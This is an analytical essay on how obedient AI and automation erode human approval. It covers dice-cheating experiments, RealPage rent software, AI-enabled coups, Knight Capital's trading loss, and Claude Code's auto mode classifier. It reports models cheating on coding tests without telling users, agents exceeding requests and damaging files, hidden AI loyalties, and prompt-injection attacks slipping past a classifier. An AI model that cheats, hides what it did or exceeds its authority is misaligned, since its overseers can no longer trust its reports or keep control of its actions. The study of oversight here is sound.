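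Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests to cheat at dice. The most likely explanation for the different results in the two tests is that covering up a violent crime is much more serious than misreporting a die roll, although the tests also differ in other ways. A model's refusal rate depends on the request, so a model that refuses to hide a crime may still remove a safety check when its user asks.

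Some newer models refuse harmful requests more often than their predecessors, while others refuse less often. The research organisation FAR.AI tests whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, it found that GPT 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted this less than 10% of the time, continuing a decline from earlier models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had attempted it 35% of the time, but its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, hardly ever refused. Even the more cautious developers haven't solved the problem. In July 2026, Anthropic described simulations in which leading models, acting as agents, helped users commit fraud.

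Some models also cheat without being asked. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks that they couldn't complete honestly because one of the tests contradicted the task. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, and they reported the contradiction in all but two. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its 120 attempts. The three models that cheated clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27% of their cheating attempts. Because nobody asked them to cheat, this is a failure of obedience, and it makes delegation riskier for the principal.

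### Refusing to cheat and refusing to drop an approval step

In the *Nature* experiments, machines carried out fully dishonest requests a little over twice as often as people did. The experiments measured the kind of quantity that *q* stands for in the model of spreading delegation, but only for requests to cheat.

Most employees who would refuse to falsify a tax return would remove an approval step if their manager told them to, because the order is lawful and managers have the right to decide how their department works. People and machines could therefore refuse this kind of request at nearly the same rate. The difference could also be large, because staff whose jobs depend on the approval step have a reason to resist that nobody has in a die-roll task. The human agents in the experiments were anonymous strangers working for cents, with no boss who could dismiss them and no chance to argue.

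A more direct experiment would give office staff and AI agents the same order to switch off a review step. The step would be useless in some cases and catch serious errors in others. The researchers would record who complied, who asked questions first, and how many days it took for the step to be switched off.

AI refusals may keep junior staff from bypassing an approval step. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade rules, including unjust and absurd ones. A clerk who asks an AI for a way around the pricing desk might therefore be refused. But these refusals wouldn't stop the broker's owner, who can abolish the rule instead of evading it.

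A principal whose request is refused can also ask someone else. If each employee independently has a 42% chance of complying, there is an 80% chance that at least one of three will. When a request needs only one willing person, refusals therefore mostly delay it.

### How RealPage took rents away from leasing agents

RealPage, a Texas company that sells software recommending rents to landlords, deliberately removed staff reluctance from rent-setting. Leasing agents tended to lower the rent when a flat stood empty, and they sometimes hesitated to raise it. Jeffrey Roper, whom RealPage hired in 2004 to improve the software, told ProPublica, a news organisation that investigated the company in 2022, that agents were often peers of the people they rented to. He said there was "way too much empathy going on" and gave this as one reason for moving pricing off-site.

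Landlords had a lot to gain from the software. In 2006, after Camden Property Trust began using it, tenant turnover rose by about 15 percentage points, but revenue grew by 7.4%. Another RealPage executive said very few property managers would be willing to raise rents by double digits in a single month if they set them by hand.

The agents' caution wasn't always good for the landlord. At one group of Camden townhouses, staff wanted to offer discounts because construction had closed the street behind them. The software recommended raising the rent instead, and the townhouses rented for significantly more than the staff expected, though the discount would have been better for tenants.

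Property staff could still object to RealPage's rent recommendations. Former RealPage employees told ProPublica that landlords adopted as many as 90% of them, and a former executive said that staff typically pushed back on 10% to 20%. At a building near Dallas, steep rent increases slowed leasing sharply. The staff asked for a review, and the landlord then raised rents more gradually.

Automatic acceptance can remove this last chance to object. When a landlord switches it on, the software applies any recommended rent within set limits without anyone's approval. According to the trade publication RISMedia, the US Department of Justice claimed that RealPage pushed landlords to accept its recommendations automatically.

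The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024, mainly because its software used confidential data from competing landlords, which critics said helped them raise rents together. The two sides announced a settlement in November 2025 that did not require RealPage to pay damages or admit wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). The *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) bars RealPage, with narrow exceptions, from using rivals' confidential data to generate its rent recommendations. RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting a recommendation or make it harder to reject one, and it may offer automatic acceptance only if each user sets their own limits. RealPage said it had already made or planned these changes.

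A court approved the settlement in May 2026, although MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) calls the approval final in its headline and preliminary in its summary.

The settlement protects a landlord's ability to overrule the software, but it doesn't require anyone to approve a rent. A landlord can still set generous limits and leave automatic acceptance on.

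RealPage's software is much simpler than the obedient AI in the six-step argument, and obedience may not have been essential. Human analysts who worked in a head office and never met a tenant might have raised rents just as firmly. But the case does show that human reluctance was slowing a change that landlords found profitable, and that the software's designers saw that reluctance as an obstacle to remove.

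### When power needs many people

A landlord needs only one willing person or program to raise a rent, but someone who wants to seize a country needs thousands of soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate or at least stand aside. Kulveit and colleagues treat these people's ability to refuse as a limit on every government.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine what happens without this limit in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They argue that sufficiently advanced AI could allow a very small group, or even one person, to take over an established democracy. Leaders could replace government and military staff with AI that is loyal to them alone. The head of an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty that security tests fail to detect. Or a few officials could keep the most powerful systems for weapons development,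 persuasion and hacking to themselves. Replacing staff with loyal AI is the closest to the argument about obedience, because the AI would carry out orders that people might have refused. An AI with a secret loyalty is also obedient, but to someone other than the principal who believes they are in charge.

Anthropic addresses this concern in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave. Anthropic writes that illegitimate power grabs have always needed many people to go along with them, and that AI could make those people unnecessary. It therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters or an employee might refuse to break antitrust law.

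This would not stop the freight broker. The constitution's criteria for legitimacy are whether someone gains power through a fair process, remains accountable and acts openly. A company that lawfully and openly closes its own pricing desk would meet them.

The usual reply to the argument about many hands is that human subordinates mostly obey, whatever the order. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in 1961 and 1962, an experimenter told participants to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that. According to *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026), 65% of participants went to the maximum of 450 volts. Critics object that the laboratory was highly artificial, but the result is still a reason not to assume that people will refuse a terrible order.

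Refusals can stop an order even when most people obey. Suppose an order succeeds only if ten people in a row carry it out, and each has an independent 65% chance of obeying. All ten will obey only 1.3% of the time. If each obeys 98% of the time, as some models did in the die-roll task, the order succeeds 82% of the time. Real plotters choose loyal subordinates and replace those who refuse, so their chances would be better than 1.3%. But seeing others refuse can also make people more likely to refuse. When Milgram's participants sat beside two others who refused to continue, only about 10% went to the maximum shock.

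Copies of one AI model are unlikely to make independent choices like this. If a government runs its offices on a single model and one copy carries out an order, the others probably will too. But if the developer has trained the model well, the same uniformity could make refusal far more dependable than in any army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that no single developer's choices determine which orders the AI refuses.

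Those choices can also change. Thousands of officials each decide for themselves what to refuse, whereas a developer can change its model's limits for every copy at once, and a customer as powerful as the Pentagon can demand that it do so.

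## Electronic trading after people stopped approving orders

In the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most trades in financial markets, but almost all trading in shares, futures and currencies is now electronic. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), *high-frequency trading* firms had taken over market making on most exchanges by the late 2000s. A market maker constantly offers to buy and to sell a share, and earns the *spread*, the gap between the two prices. People at these firms write the software and decide how much money to risk, but nobody approves an order before it goes out.

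This happened years before language models. The programs that replaced human traders were simpler, and none could refuse an instruction.

### Why a slower trader loses

Suppose a share trades at about £10 on two exchanges. On the second exchange, a market maker offers to buy it at £9.99 and sell it at £10.01.

1. Good news pushes the price on the first exchange up to £10.05.
2. The market maker's offer to sell at £10.01 is now *stale*, meaning out of date and too cheap.
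3. Every fast firm that watches both exchanges sees this at nearly the same moment. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, and its rivals send orders to buy.
4. The second exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If a rival's order gets there first, the rival pays £10.01 for shares worth £10.05, and the market maker loses 4 pence on each.

Traders call this *latency arbitrage*, or sniping. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) traces the problem to a rule left over from human trading, that whoever comes first gets served first. A computer applies this rule far more literally than a person would. Even if every firm sees the news at the same instant and owns the same equipment, one message must come first and its sender takes all the profit, so a firm always gains by being even slightly faster.

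In the paper's theory, equally fast firms are equally likely to win a race. If one of five such firms is the market maker, then one time in five it withdraws its offer before another firm can take it, but a market maker slower than the others never withdraws in time.

A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to something on a screen. If software can respond in ten microseconds (millionths of a second), adding one human click makes the response about 25,000 times slower. The firm then loses the race to trade, whether the person clicking is a stubborn sceptic or someone who approves everything.

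To trade faster, firms have paid for microwave links between cities, cables under oceans, and sites next to exchanges or on the exchanges' roofs. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes this race for speed as a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between the two freight brokers. Every firm has to buy speed to protect itself, and investors pay for it through wider spreads.

But the dilemma is about spending on speed, and the loss of human approval was a separate change that had a better result. Aquilina and colleagues credit the move from human to electronic trading with clearly lowering trading costs, mostly in the early years, which benefited investors. Much of the later spending only determined which firm's software was fastest.

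### What the races cost

Ordinary market data leave out failed attempts to trade, so researchers could see the winner's trade but not who lost the race, or even that there had been one. Aquilina and colleagues obtained the full record of messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange for 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015, a total of 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

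They found that each share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winning message arrived slightly after the losing one, but won because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares. When the researchers also counted attempts up to three milliseconds apart, the figure rose to 44%. Six firms won 82% of the races.

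The average race was worth only about £2, and the winner lost money in about a fifth of them. Together, the races worked like a tax of roughly half a basis point, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would cut investors' trading costs by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide.

These figures describe one exchange more than a decade ago. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) found an average of 68 latency arbitrage opportunities per share per day among 120 US shares between 2010 and 2023, and as many as 1,211 on some days. Opportunities and races are different measures, so the two averages don't show that London was worse. Slower access to prices also puts traders at a disadvantage. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) reports that in 2015 and 2016, US traders who relied on the combined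 public price feed saw changes about 1,128 microseconds after they happened, while those with direct feeds saw them within tens of microseconds. The public feed has since become faster.

Slower participants mostly kept trading despite losing money to faster firms. Firms outside the top six supplied 58% of the offers that race winners took. A pension fund that plans to hold a share for years can spend a week deciding whether to buy it, and losing half a basis point on the purchase hardly matters. Firms competing on speed could not win with a human approver, so they faced severe pressure to remove that step or leave the market. The pressure was much weaker among investors competing to choose good shares, and many of them still leave that choice to people.

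### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. On 1 August 2012, a software error cost it more than $460 million. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains how in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A function called Power Peg had once done this job. It counted the shares already traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg could still stop.

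The new code Knight installed in July 2012 reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician did not copy the code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Power Peg kept sending orders because it could no longer detect that the customers already had their shares.

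In about 45 minutes, Knight's software turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had never meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost about $10 million for every minute the software ran, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The July after the error, Knight's parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO.

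Losing track of a completed order is an ordinary mistake. A clerk who made it might have bought the same shares two or even ten times before asking why the order was still open. Knight's software repeated the mistake thousands of times for each customer order, without a pause for anyone to question it. The SEC noted in its order against Knight that the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event.

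The software did what Knight had configured it to do, but nobody at Knight wanted those trades. An AI that understood what Knight wanted would probably have stopped once the customers' orders were filled. The case therefore shows the danger of literal execution, and it applies less directly to AI that follows the intent of an instruction as well as the words.

Knight's staff had several chances to intervene. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the order software and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise an alarm, lagged when trading was heavy, and couldn't block orders.

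Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the software kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

These people were watching the system and had the authority to stop it, but they didn't understand what it was doing. They couldn't have approved each order at 1,500 trades a second, but the SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. That check might have taken a few minutes in July and wouldn't have delayed any trades.

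### From approving orders to setting limits

The SEC had adopted its *market access rule* in November 2010, almost two years before the accident. It requires every broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block an order before it goes out if it looks wrong, seems to duplicate another, or would take a customer or the firm past a preset financial limit. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

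Such checks take time, and a firm that ran them alone could lose races to firms that didn't. Because the rule binds every broker, none can lawfully gain an advantage by having no limits. The rule works like the fine in the freight brokers' game. It is also easier to enforce than a rule requiring human approval, because an inspector can test whether software blocks an oversized order.

The rule didn't prevent the accident at Knight, which had been breaking it for about a year. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when one of its desks traded on leftover test data, but it fixed only that fault. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes that the SEC's case against Knight was its first under the rule. Knight paid $12 million to settle, less than 3% of what the accident had cost, so other brokers probably learned more from the loss than from the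 penalty.

US exchanges have their own checks. They halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% they close for the day. Individual shares also have *price bands*, which prevent trades too far from the recent average price. If a share's price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

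A five-minute trading halt gives people enough time to find out whether a price is falling because of real news or a faulty program. This restores some of the delay that human traders used to provide. A firm that paused alone would lose business to rivals, but a halt stops every firm at once.

People stopped approving each order and set limits instead, while keeping the ability to change or stop the system. Programmers are now making the same change with AI coding agents. The weakness is that a limit catches only what its designer thought of. Knight capped the price of its orders, but the cap didn't apply to orders received before the opening, and all 212 orders that caused the disaster arrived then. Its $2 million account limit failed because Knight had never connected it to anything that could stop an order.

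None of these rules ended the race for speed. Regulators in several countries have investigated high-frequency trading but haven't broadly agreed on what to do. Aquilina and colleagues favour a change in how exchanges work, such as *frequent batch auctions*. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and match them all at one price. Arriving five microseconds early would rarely matter, so firms would have to compete on price. Batch auctions wouldn't bring back human approval, since a tenth of a second is too short for a person to react.

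### AI agents and the same markets

An ordinary trading program follows rules that its makers wrote and tested. An AI agent can work out its own steps, and trading firms have been much slower to trust it. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is a survey carried out with another regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the main results:

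| How firms use AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| To support decisions that people control | 80% |
| To act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| With conditional autonomy | 22% |
| With broad autonomy | 2% |

About 100 firms completed the full survey, and they reported on their own practices. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites a Financial Times report that fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades within the next year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI make trading decisions on its own.

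These firms are among the most competitive in the world, and an AI agent would presumably trade alone if they asked it to, so compliance is not what holds them back. One likely reason they don't let agents trade alone is that language models respond far too slowly for trades where microseconds matter, and ordinary software already makes those trades. Agents might be more useful for choosing what to buy, but taking a few minutes for human review does little harm there. The pressure to drop that review would grow if agents became clearly better than people at choosing, or if many firms wanted to act on the same advice at once.

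People can also approve what they don't understand. In the same survey, only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' safety assurances.

Regulators have become more worried over the past year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026 the Bank was testing whether AI agents would move as a herd, while rejecting a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

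In June, the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that relying on a human in the loop for everything agents do is "unlikely to be realistic". She suggested studying circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. In September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

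A market-wide switch addresses a danger that limits on individual firms would miss. Many agents could react to the same news in the same way, draining deposits from a bank or deepening a fall in prices. The Financial Policy Committee warned in November that this could happen even when every agent works as intended, Business Quarter reports. The committee thinks important parts of finance still make only limited use of agents, and wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority. The Bank is also working with the Bank for International Settlements on simulated markets in which AI agents manage portfolios.

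The United States has relied more on existing rules. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, lists AI agents acting without human approval as a risk. Ruppert, a FINRA executive, writes in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that brokers are beginning to explore agents, including some that execute trades, and reminds them that securities law applies whatever technology they use. A broker that let an AI agent send orders to an exchange would therefore still need the controls that Knight lacked.

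### How far the comparison goes

Trading is strong evidence that competition can remove human approval, but weak evidence that obedience speeds this up. Firms stopped using human approvers because people were slow, and would have done so however willing the approvers were. The software had never been able to refuse instructions, so there is no period of less obedient software to compare with. In the earlier model of how delegation spreads, fast trading belongs in the row where delegating firms have a very large advantage and obedience makes little difference.

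Few other industries reward speed as heavily as high-frequency trading. A freight broker that takes two minutes to answer instead of one may lose some customers, but a competitor that answers ten microseconds sooner won't take them all. Human approval should therefore last longer in freight than it did in trading, and whether staff or software are willing to remove it could matter more there.

Trading is also unusually easy to limit. Every order has a price and a quantity, so a regulator can write a rule that software can check, whereas a common limit for AI developers would first need an agreed measure of what to limit. All orders in a share pass through a small number of exchanges, which can halt trading for everyone at once. Exchanges can also cancel some trades at clearly mistaken prices, a way of undoing mistakes that has no comparable version in a hospital or an army, although enough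 of Knight's trades were left in place to cost it $460 million.

Even with these advantages, the new checks arrived late. High-frequency firms had already taken over market making when the SEC adopted the market access rule in 2010, and the SEC didn't punish anyone for breaking it until 2013.

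## Coding agents and the end of the approval prompt

Programmers have recently made the same change as traders, but with software that follows instructions in plain language. A *coding agent* is an AI that writes and edits code, runs commands on a computer and corrects its own errors until it finishes the task. Its commands need watching as much as its code, because a command that deletes a database or sends a password to a stranger may leave no trace in the finished program.

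Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before every file change and command, so users couldn't give it a large task and walk away, as Anthropic explained in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In March 2026 the company introduced an optional *auto mode*, in which a second AI, instead of the user, checks the agent's actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on 7 August that new sessions on individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. In late October Anthropic began extending the default to most Claude apps. Users can return to manual approval by pressing two keys.

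### A classifier instead of a person

Under the old arrangement, Claude Code stopped, showed the user a command and waited for a yes or no. In auto mode, most of these decisions go to a *classifier*, a model that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design at launch:

1. The agent can read files, search, and edit code inside the project without any check. Programmers keep a history of their code, so they can see and undo these edits.
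2. Other actions, such as most commands, go to the classifier, which gives a quick yes or no. At this stage it blocks too readily, stopping 8.5% of harmless actions.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the action again and reasons at length. This cuts the share of harmless actions it blocks to 0.4%.
4. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

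The classifier checks whether the user authorised an action as well as whether it is dangerous. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent finds several jobs running on a shared computer and tries to delete the one with the closest name, the classifier should block the deletion because the job may belong to someone else. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action it should block.

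Auto mode therefore mostly enforces obedience. It stops an agent that goes beyond its instructions, but a user who clearly asks for something unwise will usually get it. Exceptions include sending a company's code or passwords to outsiders, which the classifier should never approve. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### Approving without reading

Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This doesn't prove that they didn't read the requests, because a perfectly careful user would also have approved 97% if that share of the commands were harmless.

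But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. Many of those plans were probably not dangerous, just different from what the user wanted, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. Still, they suggest that people pay attention to plans. A user sees a plan once, in ordinary language, but may see hundreds of permission requests that show only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents that damaged their users' files, gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

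*Approval fatigue* is the tendency of people who receive many requests to stop paying attention to what they are approving. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity consider it a central weakness of human approval. An attacker could exploit it by sending a stream of harmless requests before a harmful one.

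Many users had already found ways to stop the requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with the checks bypassed. By June 2026, nearly half of its command-line users had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and almost all of them had a rule broad enough to allow practically anything.

These users clearly wanted fewer interruptions, but they may not have wanted less control. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because someone who clicks "yes" 50 times may just be tired.

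### A dangerous command among harmless ones

To test whether people catch dangerous permission requests, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

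The testers rejected 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full results:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both a person and the classifier, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, which is almost the same as the classifier alone.

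The testers also got worse during a session, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since even fresh testers missed about five in six.

The testers worked in a test environment, not in their own code. Someone who could lose a real customer database might read more carefully than a paid tester who wants to finish the session. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. We can't tell from the study which effect is larger, so 13.6% is a poor guide to how much a typical programmer catches at work.

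Independent research suggests that the problem extends beyond paid testers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Asked about seven types of action, such as reading passwords or running destructive commands, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, and the difference from other developers could easily be due to chance.

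Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more carelessly. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approvals without close review. All of these figures are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent all developers.

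Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Some wrote rules in advance instead of approving each action, and those rules blocked even less. Limits set in advance can therefore fail with agents too, as they did at Knight Capital.

### Harm in real sessions

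Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026, all of which its safety systems had already flagged as worrying. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database, and judged how clearly the user had asked for it. It found harm of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

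Because these are shares of flagged sessions, they don't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 manual sessions raise a flag, and 30 in every 1,000 auto mode sessions do, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. Serious unintended harm would then occur in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, making auto mode slightly worse. These flag rates are invented, but the comparison depends on the real ones, which Anthropic didn't give. People may also save manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse however well they checked.

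In a smaller test on real mistakes, Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had tried to do more than its user wanted. The classifier at launch missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

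The classifier is also meant to stop *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 such attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. The success rate was 5.83% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar automatic review mode. But with all checks switched off, the rate against the newest Claude models was still only 0.09%, so most of their protection in this test came from the agents themselves and not from the classifier.

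Willison (2026), a software developer, agrees in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant approval requests don't keep anyone safe. But Willison points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants more independent evidence about prompt injection. For example, a software package might include instructions for the agent to download some files with a particular tool before running the package's tests. If the tool is malicious, the command looks like a normal part of the job, and Willison doubts any version of auto mode could catch it.

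### The software was asking and the people were obeying

In the six-step argument, reluctant people slow delegation and obedient software speeds it up. Claude Code partly reversed these roles. The software kept stopping for approval because Anthropic had designed it to, and its users mostly did what was needed to make it continue.

Many users had asked for delegation by bypassing the checks or choosing auto mode when it was optional, and Anthropic made delegating easier. If the argument is right, developers will do this when customers want fewer approvals. From August, though, Anthropic went beyond these requests by also choosing auto mode for people who had never picked a setting.

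Some people inside companies still resisted giving up human approval. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers hated approving commands one by one, but skipping the checks was unacceptable for security and legal reasons. One engineer, Kai Zhou, started building a substitute in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person. Zhou dropped the project when auto mode arrived, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories that Anthropic published.

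Claude Code already had a setting that ran everything without approval, and the agent would have complied. Nuro didn't use the setting at first because nothing reliable would have replaced the person approving the agent's actions, and it changed its mind when it got a check it trusted more. If obedience were the main explanation for the loss of oversight, a compliant agent should have been enough for Nuro to drop the approvals.

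The manual approval that people gave up was also weak. If people at work catch about as few dangerous commands as the testers, who caught 13.6%, replacing them with a better check sacrifices little safety. People also kept reviewing some of the decisions they cared about. Zhou returns to manual approval when Claude comments on a colleague's code. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, checks each command by hand when working on live systems. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, an engineering manager configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic usage data in which experienced users similarly let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

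Plans are the most important decisions that people still review, but rejecting many plans doesn't guarantee independent judgement. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to study data with a coding agent and recommend a policy. The work involved four choices, each with two reasonable options, and a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, 77% justified their choices with the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

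The experiment shows how people can approve every important decision and still leave most of them to the AI. A user may reject a plan because it changes too many files, yet never question the assumption behind it. Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the experiment doesn't show that the analysts would have accepted a bad plan.

### What did users gain?

Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic reports that people on team and enterprise plans who adopted auto mode shipped about 25% more *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that others can review before they join the main program.

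If auto mode caused all of this increase, waiting for approval had previously taken up a fifth of the time needed to finish a change. But developers chose whether to use auto mode, and people who adopt new tools early are often unusually productive already. At one company, developers who started using AI early had already been producing nearly two standard deviations more than their colleagues. The 25% figure may therefore greatly overstate auto mode's effect. It also doesn't show that any firm lost customers because its programmers kept approving commands by hand.

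Even if the 25% figure is accurate, it is small compared with a ninefold increase in uninterrupted work. One reason is that finished code still has to pass review.

### An order to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed the company's 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and by the end AI had written about 90% of them.

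Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI, then kept growing with experience until it had doubled after about nine months. The AI would have followed instructions from the first day, but its obedience didn't remove the main delay, which was the time people took to learn how to use it. Newer projects gained the most, while AI made little difference in older ones.

Reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew only by half, and the company filled most of the gap with automated review:

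| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew faster. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later. The number with some human review rose from 89 to roughly 211, while the number with none rose from 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment.

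The share of changes that developers later had to reverse stayed flat, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They caution that reversals don't capture hidden defects, outages or code that becomes hard to maintain. Many of the old reviews may have caught little, as with permission requests, or the damage may take longer than a year to appear.

The company ordered more output, and human review fell as a result. Similarly, the dial in the dice experiments let people ask for profit without having to ask for a lie. Toward the end, the company also made a more direct decision to delegate, sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. The study has no data on rivals, so it shows how pressure for output affects review, but not whether a company that kept full human review would have lost.

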